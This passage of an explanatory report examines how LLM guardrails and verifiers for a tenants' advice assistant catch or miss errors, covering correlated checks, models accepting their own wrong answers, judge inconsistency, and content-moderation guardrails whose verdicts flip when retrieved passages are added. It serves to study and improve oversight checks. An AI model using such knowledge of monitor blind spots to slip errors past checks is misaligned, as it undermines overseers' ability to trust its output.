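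False rejections depend more on the difficulty of the question. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When a judge gets a hard problem wrong, it may reject a correct solution. This might happen in the tenants' assistant with questions that require adding up dates.

The catch rate also depends on which kinds of error a model makes. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tested an automatic detector of invented figures and claims in financial text against human labels on 50 samples. The detector missed 1.1% of the overt errors but about 46% of the subtler ones, such as unsupported magnitudes and implied claims. At those rates, it would catch about 90% of a model's errors if 80% of them were overt, but about 63% if only 20% were.

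Even the false rejection rate can change with the model. Six of that detector's seven false alarms about overt errors came from one model, which had copied figures correctly but written them in a form like "$5 million" that triggered the detector.

Checks that compare several answers to the same question have a similar weakness. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) distinguishes "flickering" errors, where a model gives a different wrong answer each time, from "ghost" errors, where it repeats the same wrong answer. Ghost errors are harder to detect, and their share of all errors varies by model. The same question can produce a ghost error in one model and a flickering error in another.

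### Planted and natural errors

The charity therefore needs to measure what share of its own model's errors the guardrail catches. The quickest way to get test cases is to plant errors, for example by changing "21 days" to "30 days" in 200 good answers. But planted errors may be easier to detect than the ones the model makes.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts benchmarks by how their errors arose. Natural errors occur in ordinary model output, semi-natural errors occur under conditions researchers set up to provoke them, and synthetic errors are constructed. A detector's score on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

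Synthetic errors vary a lot in how hard they are to detect. Embedding similarity easily detected the artificial errors in *The Semantic Illusion*, which were answers swapped in from other questions, so a question about deposits might get an answer about parking. The method failed on HaluEval, where the errors were mostly subtle rewordings or plausible inferences.

Chen and colleagues tested a detector trained on HaluEval and found that it caught a much smaller share of natural errors than of HaluEval's planted ones. Their LLM judge's catch rate fell only slightly on natural errors. Tests on planted errors therefore seem to overstate a trained detector's performance more than a general judge's.

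*HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 genuine errors. The detector caught all 20. This result is encouraging for training on planted errors but imprecise, since a detector that catches 86% of genuine errors on average would also find all 20 about one time in twenty. The *HalluPeer* detector also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250, so only about 7% of its flags were right.

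Kim and colleagues, who built HALLMARK, found that tools detected real and planted faulty references about equally well. They don't claim that the two kinds are equivalent, because they had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type, too few for a statistical test to show whether the results are similar or there isn't enough data to detect a difference.

Natural errors are the better test, but they take a long time to collect. With 100 bad answers, the charity could estimate a 90% catch rate to within about 6 percentage points. Staff would have to read about 3,300 answers from the first model to find that many, or about 33,000 from the better one, which is more than three years' worth.

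Reading only the blocked answers is much quicker, but it measures the check's precision, not its catch rate. The missed errors are among the answers that passed, and with the first model, a random sample of 500 passed answers would contain only one or two. Staff could find more by sampling mostly answers that barely passed, provided they also sample high-scoring ones and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They could also provoke errors by asking the assistant about subjects that its pages barely cover. Planted errors are still useful for finding obvious faults, such as a check that passes "30 days" when the page gives 21.

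The test should also count errors in the same units as the check. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same detector output scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels mark characters, words, entities or sentences. A charity that blocks whole answers needs to know what share of bad answers the check stops, which a catch rate for individual claims doesn't measure.

### What a citation adds to the cost of an error

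The harm H depends partly on whether the tenant believes the answer, and a citation might make a wrong answer more convincing. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust in March 2024. Each of 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice. The answers came from ChatGPT, were cut to three sentences, and had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to pages that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw citations to random pages found for earlier participants' questions. All participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

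Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and that making it random lowered trust by 0.27.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence is weak. Estimated trust is only about 0.13 points higher with a random citation than with no citation, and the two estimates behind this difference each have a standard error of 0.09. The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results look more certain than they are.

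Li and Aral (2025) found a smaller effect in a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, which showed 4,927 Americans answers that Google's AI had given to nine search queries. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. Replacing one reference with a broken or irrelevant link in some of the answers that had references didn't change trust significantly. This is a milder test than random citations, since the answer's other references stayed in place. People who saw references clicked more and spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but they showed no sign of noticing the bad links.

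Two of Google's original answers already contained errors. The one on government policy to fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited the article "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". A lookup would have passed this citation because the article exists. A support check might have passed the answer too, since the article presumably recommends those policies, though for deflation.

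In a third experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed 5,151 people screenshots of a chatbot's answer, some with icons for its sources. The icons didn't raise trust significantly compared with the plain answer. People were also poor at recognizing errors. They rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 out of 5 and of right ones at 3.78, even though one wrong answer gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug.

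Together, the experiments suggest that a citation makes people slightly more trusting at most. In ordinary use, which answer people prefer may matter more. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes between pairs of answers from AI search systems. In a sample of the conversations, citations irrelevant to their claims were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). This is only a correlation, but a developer who chose a model by user votes might reward irrelevant citations.

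### Few readers check

The studies agree much more closely that people rarely look at sources. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people only had to hover over a citation to see its address, and they did so for 9.8% of the answers that had one. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references on each of several chatbot platforms, while their satisfaction stayed high. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check them.

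If one tenant in ten checks the source, tenants will catch at most about 3 of the first model's 30 errors that the guardrail misses, so the charity shouldn't rely on them as a backup.

Accurate sources do help some readers, though. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people hard factual questions along with a model's answers. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 78.2% accepted it if it had no sources, and 68.2% still accepted it if it had links to real, relevant ones. Sources also made people more likely to accept right answers. But 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link.

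More specific citations may help people tell correct statements from incorrect ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations linked each statement about a dataset to the steps of the analysis behind it. These citations raised the perceived accuracy of correct statements and lowered that of incorrect ones, although the errors were fairly obvious. But people don't always act on their doubts. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that showed 26 researchers the evidence for each claim in a model's text. The researchers trusted the text less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited it about as much.

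If the tenants' assistant wrongly answers "30 days", the mistake is less dangerous with a link to the real deposits page than with a link to an irrelevant one. The tenant may find the right number on the deposits page, especially if the link opens at the relevant sentence.

An error can also spread beyond its first reader. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same faulty reference in as many as 16 papers, and 41.5% of the researchers it surveyed said they copy reference entries without checking them. If a research assistant lets one invented reference through, many other papers may repeat it.

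When people discover an error, they may also stop trusting correct answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants described a significant loss of trust after experiencing hallucinations, 20% described a minor loss and 49% reported no loss. A tenant who stops using the assistant after one wrong deadline also loses its correct answers, so H should include that loss.

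## Does adding more checks help?

A second check for the same fault usually catches some errors the first missed, but fewer than you would expect from its test results, because the errors that reach it are hard to catch. Adding it also blocks more good answers. A lookup or a calculation often adds more than a check by another language model, because it uses different evidence.

### Independent checks in series

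Checks run in series when an answer must pass all of them. The tenants' assistant already runs a schema check, a page lookup and a support check in series, but each detects a different fault. Suppose the charity adds more support checks, and each one, like the check in the earlier arithmetic, catches 90% of ungrounded answers and wrongly stops 5% of good ones.

If the checks make their mistakes independently, each one multiplies the odds that a surviving answer is right by

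true-acceptance rate / false-acceptance rate = 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

With 3% of answers ungrounded, the odds that an answer is grounded start at 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. They rise to about 307 to 1 for answers that pass one check and to more than 260,000 to 1 for answers that pass four. But good answers must also pass every check, and four checks pass only 0.95⁴ = 81.5% of them.

| Checks | Bad answers delivered | Good answers blocked | Good answers the last check blocks per bad one it catches |
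|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 485 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 946 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1,383 | 162 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1,799 | 1,540 |

*Per 10,000 answers, of which 300 are bad.*

If a bad answer does nine times as much harm as blocking a good one, even the second check does more harm than it prevents. Only 30 bad answers are left for it to catch, and it could wrongly block any of more than 9,000 good ones.

### Errors that survive early checks

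Real checks are unlikely to be independent. For example, two support checks will probably both catch an answer about parking when the question was about deposits, and both may miss that an answer leaves out an exception for lodgers.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes what happens when some errors are more likely than others to pass a check. In a simple case, half of the wrong answers have a 10% chance of passing any check and the other half have a 50% chance, for an average of 30%. Of 100 wrong answers, 30 pass the first check, and 25 of those are from the half that is harder to catch. Thirteen pass the second check, compared with 9 if the checks were independent, and 6.3 pass the third, compared with 2.7. The checks are equally good, but they catch 70%, then 57%, then 52% of the errors that reach them.

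In general, if no check blocks a good answer, the share of surviving answers that are right after k checks is

p / (p + (1 − p) × mₖ)

Here p is the share of answers that are right before any check, and mₖ is the average chance that a wrong answer passes all k checks. For independent checks, each with a false-acceptance rate of 0.3, mₖ is 0.3ᵏ. If some wrong answers are more likely to pass than others, mₖ is larger.

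Han measures this variation by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. The correlation is 0 if every error is equally likely to pass, and 1 if each error either always passes or never does. In the main example, the model is wrong half the time, and the mean false-acceptance rate and the correlation are both 0.3.

| Checks | Right answers, if independent | Right answers, if correlated | Errors reaching the last check that pass it, if correlated |
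|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

*The last column follows from Han's formula.*

After one check, the independent and correlated predictions agree, so testing a single check can't reveal the correlation. After five checks, the true error rate is 20 times what independence predicts, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. Each independent check would divide the remaining errors by about 3.3. With correlated checks, dividing them by about three eventually requires doubling the total number of checks.

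### The blind-spot ceiling

So far every error has had some chance of being caught. Now suppose that the model is right 90% of the time and that 20% of its errors pass every check. Out of 100 answers, 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and no check will ever catch two of the wrong ones. Even if the checks eventually stop the other eight and never block a good answer, the share of delivered answers that are right can't exceed

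90 / (90 + 2) = 97.8%

Reducing the blind spot from 20% of errors to 10% would raise this ceiling to 98.9%. Halving the model's error rate would raise it to 99.0% if the blind spot stayed at 20%. But the blind spot might grow, since Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch.

### When another check lowers reliability

The ceiling assumes that checks never block right answers. If they do, another check raises the share of right answers only when it passes a larger fraction of the remaining right answers than of the remaining wrong ones.

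If each check on the same 100 answers stops 5% of the right ones at random and 90% of the eight wrong ones it can catch, the share of right answers among those delivered is 96.8% after one check and 97.5% after two. After two checks, almost all the remaining wrong answers are ones the checks cannot catch. The third check therefore passes 96.5% of the wrong answers but only 95% of the right ones, so the share begins to fall, reaching 96.4% after ten checks.

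In Han's example, half of the answers are right before any checks, and a check accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, though these rates vary from answer to answer. Reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty, while a calculation that assumes the checks are independent predicts almost 100%. The sixth check is the first to lower reliability, because it passes about 76% of the remaining right answers and 78% of the remaining wrong ones. At the peak, only 18% of the right answers have passed all five checks.

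Correlation between checks can also reduce the harm. If every support check rejects "three weeks" but few other correct answers, four checks will block hardly any more good answers than one. The outcome therefore depends on whether more right answers or more wrong ones pass nearly every time.

Han has tested this theory only on simulated data. Using eight simulated verdicts per error, the method predicted 95.4% reliability after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. But the simulation followed the theory's assumptions, so this shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold.

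The charity could estimate the correlation for its own checks by running two of them on 100 wrong answers from its assistant. If each accepts 30 and both accept the same 15, the correlation is

(0.15 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.29

If the checks were independent, both would accept only about nine. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. In one simulation, Han compared a case where 10% of errors always passed with one where those errors passed 97% of the time. The ceilings were 91% and 100%, but the two cases produced nearly the same data with five verdicts per error.

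### Do models miss their own errors?

Shared blind spots seem most likely when a model checks its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measuring how often the model still reached the right answer.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

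A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, because 28 is 65% less than 80. The average blind spot for 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

This figure is a ratio of two accuracies on errors that other people or models had written, although Han cites it as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking. When Tsui put models' own errors in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to catch at least that many. The blind spot was small or negative in reasoning models. In the other models, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

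Tsui's experiment has limited bearing on guardrails because a separate check usually receives the answer as input in a new request, which is similar to the condition where the models did better.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a new request. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers. The researchers also had each model judge the others' wrong answers without telling it which model had written them. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

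Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Reading medical images is harder than comparing "30 days" with a sentence on a page, so checks would probably work better for the tenants' assistant than these rates suggest.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models from the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

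Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures. This affects LLM judges because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will mark the wrong answer as correct.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences as an entailment model does. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

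9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. On 29 of the 51 they also gave the same wrong label, so 9.1% of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than a single judge's, which were wrong about 32% of the time on average, but they covered less than a third of the items.

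These figures don't directly measure false acceptances, because about half of the wrong labels on the 51 items were "contradiction", and a support check would block an answer with that label. The sentences were also ambiguous, and people often disagreed about them. But ambiguity explains only a little of the correlation, since the panel was worth 2.67 votes when Kohli used only the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed.

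### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Two models may make the same mistakes because they had similar training or because some questions are hard for any model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim, Garg and colleagues had used. Allowing for the difficulty of each question greatly reduced the correlations between models' errors and made some slightly negative.

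This doesn't prove the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If all the models share a flaw, the questions it affects will look hard. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, their errors seemed uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They say they can't tell which explanation is right.

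If some errors fool most checks, the second check will catch fewer than expected, whether because the models share training or because the questions are hard. The cause doesn't affect Han's calculation, but it matters when choosing a remedy. Another company's model may not have the shared flaw, but it will still face the same hard questions.

Some evidence also suggests that panels can work. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of judges to validate labels for online shopping data, estimates that 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 votes, but the panel still outperformed every judge in it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) used 33 imperfect checkers to choose among a model's answers. Giving the better checkers more weight raised the success rate by up to 11.2 points over a plain average of their scores. By contrast, weighting Kohli's judges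 by accuracy barely improved on a majority vote. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) reports good results from adding up votes when each checker examines a different aspect of an answer.

### A different model family

The usual advice is to check a model's output with a model from another family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and measured how much accuracy would rise if the system kept generating answers until the checker accepted one. The gain was largest with a checker from another family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking. Checking also helped more in maths and logic than in factual recall, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the model that answered.

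Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent checks. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs of judges combined two model families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult maths, found that GPT-5 was worse at catching errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers than in its own.

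Using a stronger model as the checker may matter as much as using a different model from the one that wrote the output. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing a total of 150 planted errors.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 (37%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (43%) |
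| Two by Claude | 64 (43%) |
| One by each | 85 (57%) |

Pairing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review clearly beat using two Claude reviews. But GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two, so some of the gain came from adding a better reviewer. The mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was about four percentage points and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

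Together, the two reviewers found 85 of the 150 planted errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96. An automatic program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and Song didn't check the matches by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain.

### Lookups and code

A lookup, as in HALLMARK's two-stage reference checker, adds evidence that the models don't have. But it won't stop a "30 days" answer that cites the real deposits page, and neither will a second lookup.

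Checks written in code can also miss the same errors every time. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), a system accepted a model's answer if it passed a set of public tests. Stricter final tests then rejected 25 of the 69 accepted answers from one model and 11 of the 62 from another. All 95 answers that failed the public tests would also have failed the final ones, so the public tests rejected no good answers. Rerunning the same tests would normally give the same results, so only new tests could find the remaining errors.

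Several programs run in series can also overlap. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) had models explain credit card recommendations and ran four checks in code on each claim. The checks covered whether the cited evidence existed, whether the names and numbers came from the data, and whether the evidence was of the right type for the claim. After one round of corrections, 841 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's claims failed. All 841 failed the evidence-type check, so the other three checks stopped no additional claims. For GPT-4o-mini, the other three stopped an additional 20 claims out of 672.

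Gupta's number check wrongly rejects 2400.0 when the data has 2400.00. It also examines only the numbers that the model lists as cited, so a wrong number can pass if it's in the sentence but not in the list. Checks that models write can be worse. In Yin and colleagues' tests, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected every solution, and adding one of those to a series of checks would block everything.

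Evidence also helps when a model does the checking. Jin and colleagues had a model name a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced the share of wrong answers the model accepted by an average of 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method in which it judged independently of its first answer.

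For the tenants' assistant, a good second check would be a program that converts phrases like "three weeks" to 21 days and then compares every deadline in the answer with the numbers on the cited page. It could catch a wrong "30 days" even when an LLM judge missed it. The charity should test the program on wrong answers that the judge has already accepted, because a catch rate measured on all wrong answers would count many that the judge catches anyway. If the program caught half of a 20% blind spot without blocking any good answers, it would raise the ceiling from 97.8% to 98.9%, which rerunning the judge could not do, however many times it ran.

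## How consistent are guardrail verdicts?

A check written in ordinary code gives the same output the same verdict every time. An LLM judge usually does too, but its verdict on a borderline output can change between runs. That verdict can also change when the wording or surrounding text changes, or when the provider updates the model.

Suppose two tenants ask about deposits on the same morning and the assistant gives both the same answer. The support check passes one copy and blocks the other, so one tenant gets the deadline and the other has to phone the charity. One of the verdicts must be wrong, but a test that runs the check once per answer wouldn't show the contradiction.

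### Three kinds of consistency

| What changes | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The check runs twice on the same answer. | Share of pairs of runs that disagree |
| The wording or the surrounding text, but not the meaning | "21 days" becomes "three weeks", or the prompt gains an irrelevant page. | Share of verdicts that differ from the original verdict |
| The date | The charity checks the same 200 answers in March and September. | Share of verdicts that differ, compared with two runs on the same day |

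The first measure is a flip rate. If a check accepts an answer with probability p, two independent runs disagree when one accepts and the other rejects, which has a probability of

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The flip rate can be defined as the probability that two runs of a check give different verdicts on the same answer. For a borderline answer that the check accepts 70% of the time, this is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, or 42%. Some researchers instead define it as the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict, which is 30% for the same answer. Flip rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

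Raw agreement can make a useless check look consistent. If a check passed 95% of answers at random, two runs would still agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used to compare 21 LLM judges with human labels, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The random check scores 0, and a perfectly consistent check scores 1. A check that also passes 95% of answers but gives the same verdict twice 97% of the time scores (0.97 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.68.

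### The same output, checked again

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four LLM judges decide which of two answers was better, and ran every comparison ten times. Each judge's version stayed the same, and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, was 0, so the judge should always have picked the most likely token. The table shows how often two runs of the same comparison disagreed on each of two sets of questions.

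| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, much like the borderline answer above. The true disagreement rates may be higher, because Ayyagari couldn't rule out that the cloud service sometimes returned a stored response instead of running the judge again.

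Averages hid most of this inconsistency. None of the ten models that Gemini judged switched between beating and losing to the reference model overall. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, found similar stability when it calculated faithfulness and other scores ten times on 200 cases per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. A charity that monitored only its average support score could therefore miss inconsistent verdicts for individual tenants.

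*Rating Roulette* (2025) includes SummaC, which tests whether summaries are consistent with their sources. This is closer to checking support than choosing the better of two answers is. Agreement across three runs, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle more than two runs), was low for most judges. Newer and larger models did better, and Qwen 3 came close to 0.8, the usual standard for good agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of general conversations, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

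### Why the verdict changes

Random sampling is the simplest cause of inconsistent verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged 29 deliberately close comparisons 50 times each. At the default temperature of 1, about 13% to 14% of runs differed from the majority verdict. At temperature 0, the shares fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs in the main experiment, so the order may explain some of those differences.

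Temperature 0 doesn't remove all variation, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can therefore change a sum. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. A server handles users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities depending on how busy the server is. The lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. When it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

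Such small differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But a judge that writes an explanation before its verdict may reach many points where this happens, and a different explanation can lead to a different verdict.

Verdicts can also change between runs when a score is near the threshold. If a support score varies by 0.02 between runs, an answer that scores 0.71 may fail a threshold of 0.7 on another run, while one that scores 0.96 will always pass. Changing the scoring method can have a larger effect, as with the two tiers of Amazon Bedrock's grounding check.

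### The same meaning in different words

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six content-moderation models that give each response a safety score between 0 and 1 and classify scores above 0.5 as safe. They used a language model to paraphrase each response, then counted the responses with at least one paraphrase that got the opposite verdict.

| Score of the original response | Responses with a flipped paraphrase |
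|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 0.06–0.8% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24–83% |
| 0.25 or less | 36–75% |

*Range across the six models.*

High scores were very stable, while low scores were about as unstable as middle scores. Several of the rates for low scores are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%, so some models may have given very few responses a low score. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, so some flips may have been justified. Still, when Pinneri and Louizos trained the models to give paraphrases similar scores, flips became less common. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the average flip rate over the three bands fell from 28% to 9%, and accuracy on a separate test rose by about two points.

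Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts, as GPT-5.1's false alarms in HALLMARK showed. When Yagubyan used a second prompt with the same meaning but step-by-step instructions, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each majority came from only 20 runs and many of the comparisons were close. Newer models may also be less sensitive to wording. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found that rewording users' English requests changed each general-purpose model's verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points beyond its normal variation.

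### Adding ordinary documents

In a RAG application, a guardrail may receive retrieved documents along with the text it has to judge. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding these documents changes the verdict. The study used three Llama Guard models and two GPT-oss models as content-moderation guardrails, all at temperature 0. The guardrails judged whether a question or answer was harmful, so ordinary reference text should have made no difference.

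Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful questions twice, first without added text and then with five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had found for each question. The test of answer checking used 54,179 answers from eight models. The guardrail checked each answer twice, once with only the question and once with the question and passages.

| | Checking questions | Checking answers |
|---|---|---|
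| Verdicts that changed, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across guardrails | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

*The 64% comes from 150 changed verdicts that the researchers checked by hand.*

Adding passages beyond the first made verdicts only slightly less consistent. GPT-oss-20B changed 12.4% of its verdicts on answers when given one passage and 15.5% when given eight. The passages' relevance also had only a modest effect. When the researchers substituted random passages, four of the five guardrails changed fewer verdicts on answers, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

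The added passages seem to have pushed verdicts on questions towards "safe". On 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of the guardrails' verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. Whether the passages help or harm therefore depends on what the guardrail is checking. She et al. don't report how often verdicts changed when the input stayed the same, so normal variation between runs may explain some of the changes.

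Neither remedy tested worked well. More reasoning reduced GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by only about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips on answers for all five models and on questions for three. But for four models, a larger share of the remaining flips on questions were from right to wrong.

A support check needs the documents, but the charity can send just the cited passage when that is enough. The charity can also measure how irrelevant text affects verdicts by rerunning the check on 100 claims with an unrelated page about parking added, then counting how many verdicts change.

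### Changes over time

Providers often offer a general model name that they redirect to newer versions, and a dated name that should always refer to the same version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All nine had versioned names, but only five documented a name that developers could use to fix the version, and only two listed the versions their general names currently referred to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name `deepseek-chat` while moving it through several models. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation within one version but doesn't keep that version in service.

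A model's behaviour may change even when its name includes a version date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o version dated August 2024 as an evaluator. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, though this is one small case. In HALLMARK, Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate also doubled while the model's name stayed the same.

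*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes to a model served through an API. A program sends the model the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. It then tests whether the average probabilities have shifted by more than normal variation would explain. It detected 37 changes during more than four months of hourly requests to 189 online model services. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one model this way would cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. The method also can't show whether a change affects a guardrail's verdicts, so an alert should prompt further tests.

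### Code, fixed versions and a test set

The charity should use code for any check that code can decide. Even a faulty coded rule fails the same way each time, so one failing example is enough to reproduce the fault.

For the remaining checks, the charity should use a dated model version and keep a copy of the prompt and settings. If it ran an open-weight judge on its own server, no provider could change the model. The charity could also remove the variation caused by batch size, but the judge would run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its serving software, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's post.

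A fixed test set can detect changes that these precautions don't prevent. The charity could collect 200 answers whose verdicts staff have confirmed, including borderline answers, paraphrases and answers with an irrelevant page attached. It should rerun the check on them before deploying any change to the model, prompt or threshold. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic gates that block an update if the results fall below a set standard. The charity should also run the test weekly to catch unannounced updates. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that software that monitors only errors and delays won't detect this kind of drift.

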